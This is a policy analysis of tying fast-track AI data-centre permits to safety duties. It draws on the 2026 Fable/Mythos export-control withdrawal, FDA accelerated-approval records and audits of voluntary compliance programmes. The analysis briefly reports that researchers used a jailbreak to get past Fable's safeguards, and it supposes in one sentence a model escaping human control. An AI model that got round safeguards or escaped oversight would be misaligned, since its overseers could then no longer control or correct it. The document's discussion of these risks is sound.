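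The agency has to use the right kind of approval, though. In June 2026 the bureau approved its first AI data centre on public land, near Boulder City, Nevada, by amending a right-of-way it had granted for a solar farm. An administrative judge froze the approval in September, finding that the bureau had probably acted arbitrarily in treating the two projects as much the same, and the bureau then asked to reconsider. *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger, 2026) argues that the law's list of uses for rights-of-way doesn't include data centres and that the bureau should use leases. Groetzinger writes for a conservation group that opposes the projects, but the judge's decision shows the legal risk is real. If a court cancelled an approval, any safety duties in it would probably end too.

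Grants and loans can carry duties that fit the purpose of the law that authorizes them. A loan gives the government some leverage even after construction, because it can demand early repayment if the borrower breaks the terms. But a large developer could borrow the money elsewhere, repay the government and be free of the duties, unless the contract says they continue after repayment.

Under the CHIPS Act, the government can take back up to the whole award if a company expands in countries such as China within ten years of receiving it. But the government can also give up such terms in a deal. When the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received would end.

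If an agency used the Defense Production Act to speed up a turbine order, as the Institute for Progress suggests, it could ask for security commitments first, but it would have nothing left to withhold once the turbines arrived. The Act sets a maximum fine of only $10,000 for wilfully disobeying a priority order, along with up to a year in prison. President Biden also used the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so a bargain that depends on them needs Congress to keep extending them. The last long renewal, in 2018, ran only to September 2025.

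### Why ordinary permits are a poor vehicle

Suppose Virginia's environmental office made testing AI models a condition of its permit for a data centre's diesel generators. The law behind the permit concerns air pollution, and the officials who enforce it measure emissions. The company that holds the permit might only run the building and not develop the AI models. It could also escape the condition by replacing the generators with batteries.

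Water permits have similar limits. The Army Corps of Engineers considers a broad range of public interests when it issues a wetlands permit, but its rules require conditions to relate directly to the project's impacts. NEPA doesn't help either, because it gives agencies no new powers over a project.

If an agency ignored these limits, the developer could sue. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They also look for clear permission from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance, and control over the release of frontier models would surely qualify. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, officials may be limited to one-off private orders. Another Just Security analysis predicts that courts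 would block any mandatory permit scheme for models unless a statute plausibly supports it.

The Constitution sets a further limit when a government uses a land permit to obtain property. The Supreme Court developed the rules in four cases:

- In *Nollan* (1987), California would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their land. The Court required an "essential nexus", meaning that the demand must serve the same purpose as the permit rule.
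- In *Dolan* (1994), an Oregon city wanted land for a flood plain and a cycle path from a shop owner who planned to expand. The Court said that a demand must also be roughly proportional to the project's effects.
- In *Koontz* (2013), a Florida landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and the authority denied the permit. The Court applied the same tests to demands for money and to permits that an authority refuses.
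- In *Sheetz* (2024), a California county charged a man $23,420 for roads before he could put a prefabricated home on his land. The Court held that legislators have to respect the tests as well as permit officials.

Under these rulings, a county could probably charge a data centre for the roads and water pipes it needs. It would struggle to justify a $50 million payment to an AI safety fund, because the danger from a model has little to do with the building's effects on the county. A duty to test models is harder to classify because the developer gives up neither land nor money, although it might argue that handing over secret data takes its property. Inspections are easier to defend, because the Court said in 2021 that governments can generally require health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit.

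The four cases concern people who want to use their own land. A developer has no existing right to build on a military base, so the government has much more freedom to set the terms of a lease there.

Even so, making duties cover all of a developer's models, as is needed to prevent easy evasion, carries some legal risk. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government couldn't require private groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A developer could argue that publishing a model is speech too. If courts agreed, a power to block releases would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to challenge those decisions in court. A duty to allow testing is easier to defend than a power to block releases.

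### What a contract or statute adds to an order

A signed lease is more durable than an executive order. If a new administration cancels the lease without a valid reason, the developer can sue for damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting to banks that rescued failing ones, and Congress later outlawed it. The Supreme Court held the government liable.

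But a contract protects the developer's benefit better than it protects the public. A new administration that doesn't care about model testing can leave the lease in place and never collect the bond. It and the developer can also agree to remove the duty, as happened with Intel's clawback, and neighbours and rivals would normally have no right to object.

A statute can close more of these gaps. Congress could require the agency to impose the penalty and publish every waiver, and let outsiders sue if it fails to do so. The Clean Air Act already lets citizens sue polluters. A later Congress could repeal such a law, but only in public, with a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature.

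### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the government made a developer change its behaviour without using a lease, a bond or an AI safety law. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing framework. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

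Nothing in the order's section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some critics feared that voluntary review would become licensing anyway.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the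 first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and used it to find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. It added that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

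The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that it now needs an export licence. Officials have often sent these to stop particular sales of chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the fit awkward for two reasons:

- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere.
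- The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, so it's doubtful that the person has received the technology.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers and so copy some of its abilities. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, but points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it. Legion Legaltech, a technology company, sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, before any court had settled the question.

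### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of the letter, a faster result than any lease could have produced. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company published commitments to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks proactively.

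Other developers came under pressure too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Officials could influence the release whether or not OpenAI was building on federal land.

The episode is also evidence that the government is sometimes willing to switch off a widely used system. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. But customers could still use the company's other models, and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Commerce let selected American organisations return to Mythos after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing Mythos had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A government that depended on one site for most of its AI would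 find it harder to sustain a shutdown even that long.

Under informal pressure, a developer can't know in advance what it must do. There was no published threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Some observers also suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. A lease with a written duty and a fixed penalty would have left less room for that suspicion and allowed a milder response than a worldwide shutdown.

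The official framework has not resolved this. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. In October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

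The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems right for a company that remembers officials' action in June, but only if it believes they would act again and that a court would let them. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

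Anthropic has promised early access, which also reduces what the government could gain by trading a faster permit for it. But the company's published commitments state no penalty for breaking them, and in his June letter Lutnick described a promise to work on "protocols and standards" without elaborating. A lease could attach a deadline and a $500 million bond to the same promise. Anthropic wants the government to write the rules into strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

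## What fast drug approval shows about promises made for speed

Since 1992, American drug companies have been able to sell some medicines early if they promise to finish testing them later. No conditional fast track for AI has lasted long enough to show whether developers would keep such promises. Drug companies' longer record is mixed. In one large sample, about half of the promised trials were late, and some drugs that failed their trials stayed on sale for years.

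### How accelerated approval works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. It normally wants evidence that the medicine helps people live longer or feel better, which can take years to collect. Under accelerated approval, a company with a drug for a serious disease can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

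Suppose a company has a new drug for advanced lung cancer. The process would go like this:

1. The company gives the drug to 100 patients, and tumours shrink in 40 of them. This doesn't prove that the patients will live longer, but the FDA thinks it likely enough and lets the company start selling.
2. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial, which might compare 300 patients on the drug with 300 on the usual treatment. The company and the FDA agree on a deadline.
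3. If patients on the drug live longer, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If they don't, the company can take the drug off the market, or the FDA can start proceedings to withdraw its approval.

The company earns money from the drug while the trial is running, so it can gain from delay if it expects bad results. If it expects good ones, it has a reason to finish quickly. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. Those trials may also finish sooner because a large benefit takes less time to show up. The study concluded that doctors should treat a late trial as a warning. An agency supervising an AI developer could likewise treat a late safety test as a reason to examine that model more closely.

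### How many companies kept their promises

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA required for drugs it approved between January 2012 and July 2021. The typical deadline was 3.5 years after approval. By September 2021, 100 of the trials had either finished or reached their deadline, and 54 of those were late. Companies had met or been released from 27 of the late requirements, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete, typically 1.8 years past the deadline, and companies had withdrawn the drugs in the other three cases. The study couldn't identify why the trials were late, but noted that companies face few consequences for delays.

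*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that the FDA's main drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. This share is lower than the 54% that Deshmukh and colleagues found, partly because it leaves out trials that finished late. The four most overdue were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, public health insurance programmes spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

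A more favourable study, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, looked at 30 approvals that had waited longer than the usual 3.2 years for conversion and counted 22 as on time. But 12 of the 22 were on time only under revised deadlines, so the result depends on whether meeting an extended deadline counts as keeping the promise. A contract with an AI developer should at least require the agency to publish the original deadline along with any new one.

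A completed trial may not show that the drug works. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. At least nine drugs therefore got regular approval without having shown the kind of benefit the researchers were looking for.

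The FDA often converted fast approvals to regular ones on the basis of a second stand-in measure. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40% relied on evidence that patients lived longer, while 44% relied on a stand-in, how long patients survived without their cancer getting worse. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. An AI agency could make the same mistake by releasing a developer's bond after a good benchmark score.

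Withdrawals have often been slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn cancer approvals that had rested on trials without a comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average and ten at most. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight approvals from 1992 to 2018 with a failed confirmatory trial. Only one was withdrawn because of the failure, more than 11 years after approval, although other trials later confirmed three of the other seven.

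Early access has also helped many patients. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020 and the roughly 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who used the drugs early. It estimates that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, while 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that later lost approval. Stricter enforcement could have ended some of those uses sooner without losing the gains from the most successful approvals.

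### Makena

Makena was an injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. In its first trial, 36.3% of women who took the active ingredient gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*. The trial wasn't designed to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a stand-in for healthier babies and required a second trial to check.

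The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant reduction in births before 35 weeks and no significant improvement in the babies' health.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena and requires the second trial |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the maker asks for a hearing nine days later |
| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold the hearing |
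| October 2022 | The hearing takes place over three days, and outside advisers vote |
| January 2023 | The official who ran the hearing sends her report to the FDA's leaders |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval of Makena and its generic versions |

By the time of the hearing, the Swiss company Covis owned Makena. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records that Covis agreed the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies. The advisers agreed 15 to 0, and voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence didn't show Makena prevented early births.

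But Covis argued that the trial was a poor test. Most of the women lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of early birth than those in the first trial, so the trial might have missed a real benefit. The FDA's scientists looked for a benefit among women at higher risk and found none. Fortune (2023) reported that Covis had repeatedly tried to keep the drug on the market while the company did more studies.

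The FDA therefore had a finished trial with a clear result, and the company accepted part of that result. The agency still took 30 months to go from proposing withdrawal to ordering it. An AI developer whose model failed a government test could similarly argue that the test didn't reflect how customers used the model, and after 30 months the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### Starting the trial before approval

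Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. In December 2022, Congress dealt with this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

The FDA explained how it would use the power in a draft, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The agency generally intends to require a trial that has:

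- a completion date consistent with prompt and careful work;
- enough progress and planning to suggest that it will finish on time;
- patients already enrolled.

The FDA doesn't intend to approve a drug until any required trial is under way. If it would be especially hard to keep patients in the trial after approval, the FDA may ask the company to finish enrolling them first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection when there is no outbreak to test it in.

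The 2022 law also requires companies to report on their progress about every 180 days. The FDA can set milestones such as enrolment targets, and can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

It is too early to say how much the reform has improved compliance. The typical deadline is 3.5 years, so many drugs approved in early 2023 would have had until mid-2026 to finish their trials. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in August 2025 were overdue, but most of those 18 were probably approved before the reform. The FDA had also become stricter before Congress acted. It was already asking some companies to start their trials early, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on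 withdrawals process*, and about half of all withdrawals from 1992 to early 2022 came after January 2021.

The idea would transfer well to AI. Before signing a lease, an agency could require that CAISI has tested the developer's current best model and that an outside auditor has started work. If the developer kept stalling, the agency could decline to sign.

### Vouchers that reward one act with speed for another

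Accelerated approval speeds up the same drug that the company promises to test, while a fast track for AI would speed up the construction of a building in exchange for commitments about AI models. The priority review voucher, which Congress created in 2007, is closer in structure to the AI proposal. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for faster review of a different drug, perhaps a profitable one for high cholesterol. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for medicines against public health threats.

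The voucher cuts the FDA's target for reviewing the second drug from ten months to six. The company can also sell it. Ridley (2017), in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, reported that four vouchers had sold by 2016 for an average of $200 million, or about $50 million for each month saved. Saving a month on a one-gigawatt data centre is worth roughly ten times as much, based on the Carnegie study's figures.

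Because the company earns the voucher by finishing the useful work, the FDA doesn't have to enforce a promise afterwards. However, a company can also earn one for a treatment that was developed long ago. *Priority without progress*, a review of all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded from 2007 to 2024, found that the FDA typically approved a product 8.7 years after it was first approved or used in a country where the disease is common. It concluded that the programme had mainly rewarded companies for applying for American approval of old treatments, with little effect on innovation or access. Eight of the 14 products met the World Health Organization's standards for international purchase, so many of them were useful, but often the voucher wasn't the reason they were developed.

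The tropical disease results cover only a minority of the early vouchers. According to *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, 15 of the first 22 vouchers were for rare childhood diseases, and those may have done better or worse.

An AI version might give a developer a faster environmental review for its next data centre after government hackers tried and failed to steal the weights from its current one. To avoid repeating the problem with tropical diseases, the agency would have to set a standard higher than most developers already meet, and raise it as they improve.

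Letting developers sell these vouchers would be riskier. A small company with excellent security but no plans for a large data centre could earn one and sell it for a great deal of money, which would reward good work. But the buyer might have poor security, and the public would then have helped it build faster. A drug company that buys a voucher still has to convince the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, whereas the buyer of an AI voucher would face no such check on its models.

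### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a voucher that offered faster review to drugs that served national priorities. A drug could qualify by meeting any of five priorities, including affordability and moving production to the United States (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The FDA would try to finish its review in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. A company couldn't sell the voucher or use it for another drug.

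By November 2026, the FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Not all of the speed came from the voucher programme, since one of the 12, a pancreatic cancer drug, was approved as fast as important cancer drugs typically are without a voucher. The approvals don't show whether companies cut prices or built American factories they wouldn't have built anyway.

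Critics objected most to how the FDA chose the winners. Some suspected that it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. In 2025, BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* pointed out that the criteria did not directly concern benefit to patients. *Comment RE*, from the consumer group CSPI, objected that some of the priorities fell outside the FDA's remit. Permit officials who had to judge an AI developer's safety promises could also be accused of exceeding their remit, unless they left that judgment to specialists at CAISI.

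Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the FDA of using the vouchers "to score wins for the White House". He complained that the agency issued three of them within hours of a text message from Trump to the podcaster Joe Rogan (Rep. Auchincloss's office, 2026). He also questioned the programme's legal basis, because Congress had created the earlier voucher programmes by statute but not this one.

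Others worried about safety. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In reply to such concerns, the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that drugs with vouchers must meet the same legal requirements as any others.

Even companies that might benefit wanted clearer rules. Industry groups asked how the pilot would become a permanent programme (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). At a public hearing in June 2026, the health policy scholar Lowell Schiller recommended publishing rules for choosing and evaluating products (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026, *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*).

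By then the programme had lost its sponsor, Makary, who left in May 2026. The FDA awarded no more vouchers in the following six months. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme, although the health department says the programme is continuing. Nine drugs remain in it without a clear timetable. A company that had cut its prices to earn a voucher would have reason to regret doing so, and an AI developer might hesitate to spend $1 billion on security for a fast track that depended on one official. By contrast, the tropical disease voucher, which Congress wrote into law, has survived changes of president since 2007.

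### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like drug companies, AI developers would receive the benefit first and owe the proof later, and the regulator's position would weaken once people depended on the product. But some promises would be easier for an AI developer to keep. A confirmatory trial may take several years and need hundreds of patients, whom a company can struggle to recruit even when it tries hard. A developer can give CAISI access to a finished model almost immediately. The share of drug trials that were late, 54%, therefore probably overstates how often developers would miss a simple deadline for access. A missed deadline would also be more suspicious, since the developer would have fewer good excuses.

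But drug regulators have an agreed way to test whether a drug works. They can decide in advance what difference would count as success, then give one group of patients the drug and another a placebo. Companies may dispute the result, as Covis did, but both sides know roughly what a good trial looks like. No equivalent trial exists for whether a model will escape human control, so an AI agency that set a pass mark would be relying on a stand-in measure, with much less evidence that it predicts escape.

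Late tests may also be less useful for AI than for drugs, because AI products change faster. A drug that the FDA approves today will be the same chemical in 3.5 years, so a late trial can still protect future patients. A frontier developer may have replaced its model several times by then, and the results of a test that is a year late could apply mostly to a product that few people still use.

The FDA's greatest advantage is that a company can't legally sell a new drug without its approval. If a company dislikes the terms of accelerated approval, its alternative is to finish the longer trials first, so the FDA gets its evidence either way. An AI developer, by contrast, can turn down a federal lease and still release its model. Even with its power over sales, the FDA has often waited years for the evidence it was owed. An agency that controls only a building site should expect more trouble,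 and should grant as little as possible in return for a promise alone.

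## Who would get the fast lane

Opening a one-gigawatt data centre two years early is probably worth more than $10 billion, by the Carnegie study's figures. Companies therefore have a strong reason to influence who gets that head start and on what conditions. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees rather than the public, needn't involve bribery. In a conditional fast track, large firms could write standards only they can meet, officials could give faster access to political allies, and an agency that had promoted a project could become unwilling to find fault with it.

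### How capture would work

An agency with few AI security experts would have to ask developers what good security looks like, and they would naturally describe their own. Suppose the resulting standard costs $100 million a year to meet. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, and one with $200 million would spend half. The smaller firm would stay in the ordinary queue even if it could stop the same attackers more cheaply. Outsiders should be suspicious if a standard requires a particular certificate or a minimum number of security staff when it could require a result, such as surviving a staged attack.

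Defenders of a demanding standard can reply that a powerful model stolen from a startup does as much damage as the same model stolen from Google. That is a good argument for requirements that make theft harder, but not for paperwork that merely favors companies with large compliance departments.

Even under a fair standard, an official with ten qualified applicants can favour a friend by reading that friend's file first. Officials can also use this discretion to hurt a critic, as some observers suspected when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable. To detect either abuse, outsiders could compare the time the agency took over each application, and the exceptions it made, with the applicants' donations and meetings. Most large AI companies lobby, so a winner's donation proves little by itself. A losing applicant's higher score on the agency's own criteria would be much stronger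 evidence.

A government can answer that voters elected it to set priorities and that it can't publish every national security reason for a choice. That answer justifies deciding the programme's purpose before applications arrive, but it is a weaker defence of choosing one company over another that serves the purpose equally well.

An agency can also become reluctant to enforce the rules on a project it has publicly promoted. The Energy Department wants data centres running on its land by the end of 2027, and it would also have to enforce the leases. If it found in 2028 that its first tenant had left model weights unprotected, it would be easier to issue a private warning or extend a deadline than to criticise a project its leaders had announced as a success. The clearest sign of this problem would be auditors or journalists repeatedly finding breaches that the agency had missed or excused.

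Officials who prefer cooperation argue that companies admit more to a friendly agency, so few penalties may mean that staff fix problems early. An inspector can test this by checking whether the problems have gone away.

### Three programmes for trusted companies

The federal government has long offered lighter treatment to companies that promise to do more than the law requires. Auditors have examined three such programmes in detail. Two of the three main reports are from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress: *Supply Chain Security* (2026) and *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), on a scheme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The third, *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), is from the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog inside the Environmental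 Protection Agency (EPA).

| | Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism | Performance Track | Voluntary Protection Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | EPA | OSHA |
| Years | Since 2001 | 2000–2009 | Since 1982 |
| Entry test | Documents showing that the company meets minimum security criteria; specialists check its practices later | An environmental management system, public outreach, a record of obeying the law, and two to four promises to improve | A safety system at least a year old, injury rates below the industry average in at least one of three years, and an on-site review |
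| Reward | Fewer cargo inspections and faster lanes | Low priority for routine inspections, less frequent reporting and public recognition | No routine inspections, and public recognition |
| Members | Almost 11,000 companies in 2025 | 417 sites in January 2007 | 2,174 sites in 2008 |

Importers are the largest group in the customs partnership, and the partnership's members handled just over half of US imports by value in 2023. Between October 2019 and September 2024, 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, nearly half of them drug seizures. These incidents made up about 1% of all those that US Customs and Border Protection recorded in the cargo supply chain.

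The low share doesn't show that members are safer than similar companies outside the partnership. Express couriers were involved in 81% of all incidents, and GAO's breakdown of members has no category for couriers, so the two groups are hard to compare. CBP's count also left out members' incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves. Officers inspect members' cargo less often, so they have fewer chances to find drugs in it.

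The enforcement record is easier to interpret. CBP's guidance required staff to analyse every incident involving a member, but they completed only 35 analyses in five years. They suspended or removed 166 members, although about 30 of those records appeared to be duplicates. In September 2021 officers seized prescription medicine from one air carrier in the partnership, and staff decided not to investigate but didn't record why. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of that September, including one on the day it was reinstated.

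An early GAO report, *Cargo Security*, criticised CBP for granting benefits before checking that companies had put their promised security in place. New members still receive conditional benefits before that check. In 2008 GAO recommended that CBP measure whether the partnership improved security, and in 2017 it found that CBP's data were too poor to show how far members were receiving their benefits. The law has required yearly reviews of the security criteria since 2006, but CBP first updated them in 2020, after 19 years. An AI security standard left unchanged would become useless much sooner than that.

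The EPA called **Performance Track** the "gold standard" of its partnerships and accepted about three-quarters of applicants. The agency's inspector general examined 40 members. Of the 30 that had finished a three-year cycle, only two had met all their environmental commitments, and most of the others had met about half. EPA staff had encouraged members to set targets they might miss, so these results are less damning than they sound. On average, the 40 sites had improved by 16% on the measures they chose. But a site could choose two measures and get worse on everything else without the EPA noticing.

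Most members did better than the average for their industry. Of the 35 with a recent inspection, 22 did better than their peers on every measure of legal compliance, while 13 did worse on at least one. Four members did worse than their peers on both compliance and toxic emissions. Five of the 40 had no recent inspection, so the EPA was presenting them as leaders without knowing whether they obeyed the law.

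The EPA's response to violations at member sites is the best example of an agency protecting its own project. Over five years it had collected about $6 million in penalties from these sites, but by August 2006 it had not asked any of them to leave for breaking environmental law. When official databases showed violations, programme staff themselves investigated whether the databases were wrong, instead of asking the member to prove it. They had some reason to, since the databases did contain errors. The EPA did act on its own site visits, asking 25 sites to leave because of weak management systems. A new administration closed the programme in 2009.

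**Workplace safety.** OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs more than doubled in size between 2003 and 2008, partly because the agency had made growth a priority. Members still face an inspection after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. GAO looked at the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008 and found no record in the programme's files of how its staff had responded. One of those sites had seven serious safety violations related to a death.

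Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found similar problems, concluding that 236 of 1,834 members, or 13%, weren't fully protecting their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average, and inspectors had cited the other 79 for serious, wilful or repeated violations. Most of the 236 stayed in the program. OSHA's rules let a site with high injury rates remain for up to six years and keep its exemption from routine inspections.

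OSHA replied that injury rates are only one measure of a good safety system, and that the vast majority of members were exemplary. Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP* reports that the agency has also acknowledged that the programme stretched its resources and made applicants' safety systems harder to check.

To stretch those resources, OSHA trains employees of member companies to carry out parts of its on-site reviews. These employees can recognise workplace hazards, and their help lets OSHA visit more sites, but they come from companies that benefit from the programme's good reputation. AI developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so an AI agency would be tempted to borrow staff from them in the same way.

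OSHA revised the programme in June 2026. Members must now adopt seven elements of a good safety system, a change their association supported, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026) describes a new "Elite" level for sites that have held the programme's top status for at least 15 consecutive years. A site that earned top status in 2026 couldn't reach the Elite level until 2041, however safe it was. If an AI agency offered its fastest permits on similar terms, only today's largest developers would get them for at least 15 years.

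None of these audits was designed to detect political favouritism, so they can't show how common it was. They provide much better evidence that agencies are lenient with companies they have publicly called trustworthy.

### Did members improve, or did good companies join?

Suppose the average factory in an industry has four injuries a year for every 100 workers, and a factory with two joins a safety programme. A year later it still has two. The agency can truthfully say that its member has half the industry's average injury rate, even though the programme hasn't prevented any injuries.

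To measure the programme's effect, researchers would need to compare the member factory with a similar one that didn't join. If the member's rate fell from 2 to 1.5 while the other factory's fell from 2 to 1.6, the programme might have caused only 0.1 of the member's 0.5 drop, since the rest would have happened anyway.

The workplace programme's entry test makes this mistake especially easy. A site needs an injury rate below the industry average in only one of three years, which an ordinary factory can manage by luck. After it joins, its rate returns to the average. This may explain why some members had high rates in 2013, even if they had not become more careless.

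The best evidence comes from Performance Track. A 2006 Harvard study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, which the EPA Office of Inspector General summarises, found that the EPA accepted applicants with better environmental records than those it rejected. But the study didn't find that members outperformed comparable sites that never applied. Members stood out for how much they valued public recognition, and the prospect of joining did not necessarily lead them to improve. Most members could still have beaten their industry's average, since modern plants may do so whether or not they join.

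The evidence is too poor to tell whether the workplace programme caused any improvement. OSHA paid a consulting firm to study its effectiveness, but GAO found that design flaws and low response rates made the results unreliable. The customs figures also don't compare members with similar companies outside the programme. Both programmes may have caused some improvement that nobody has measured.

Their rewards were also rather small. States carry out most environmental inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories had given Performance Track members a lower inspection priority, so many members received little beyond the EPA's endorsement. That isn't enough to make a company rebuild a factory. There is reason to expect a larger effect from an AI fast track, because a company might rebuild its security for $10 billion. But a reward that size would also give companies a far stronger reason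 to hide their failures.

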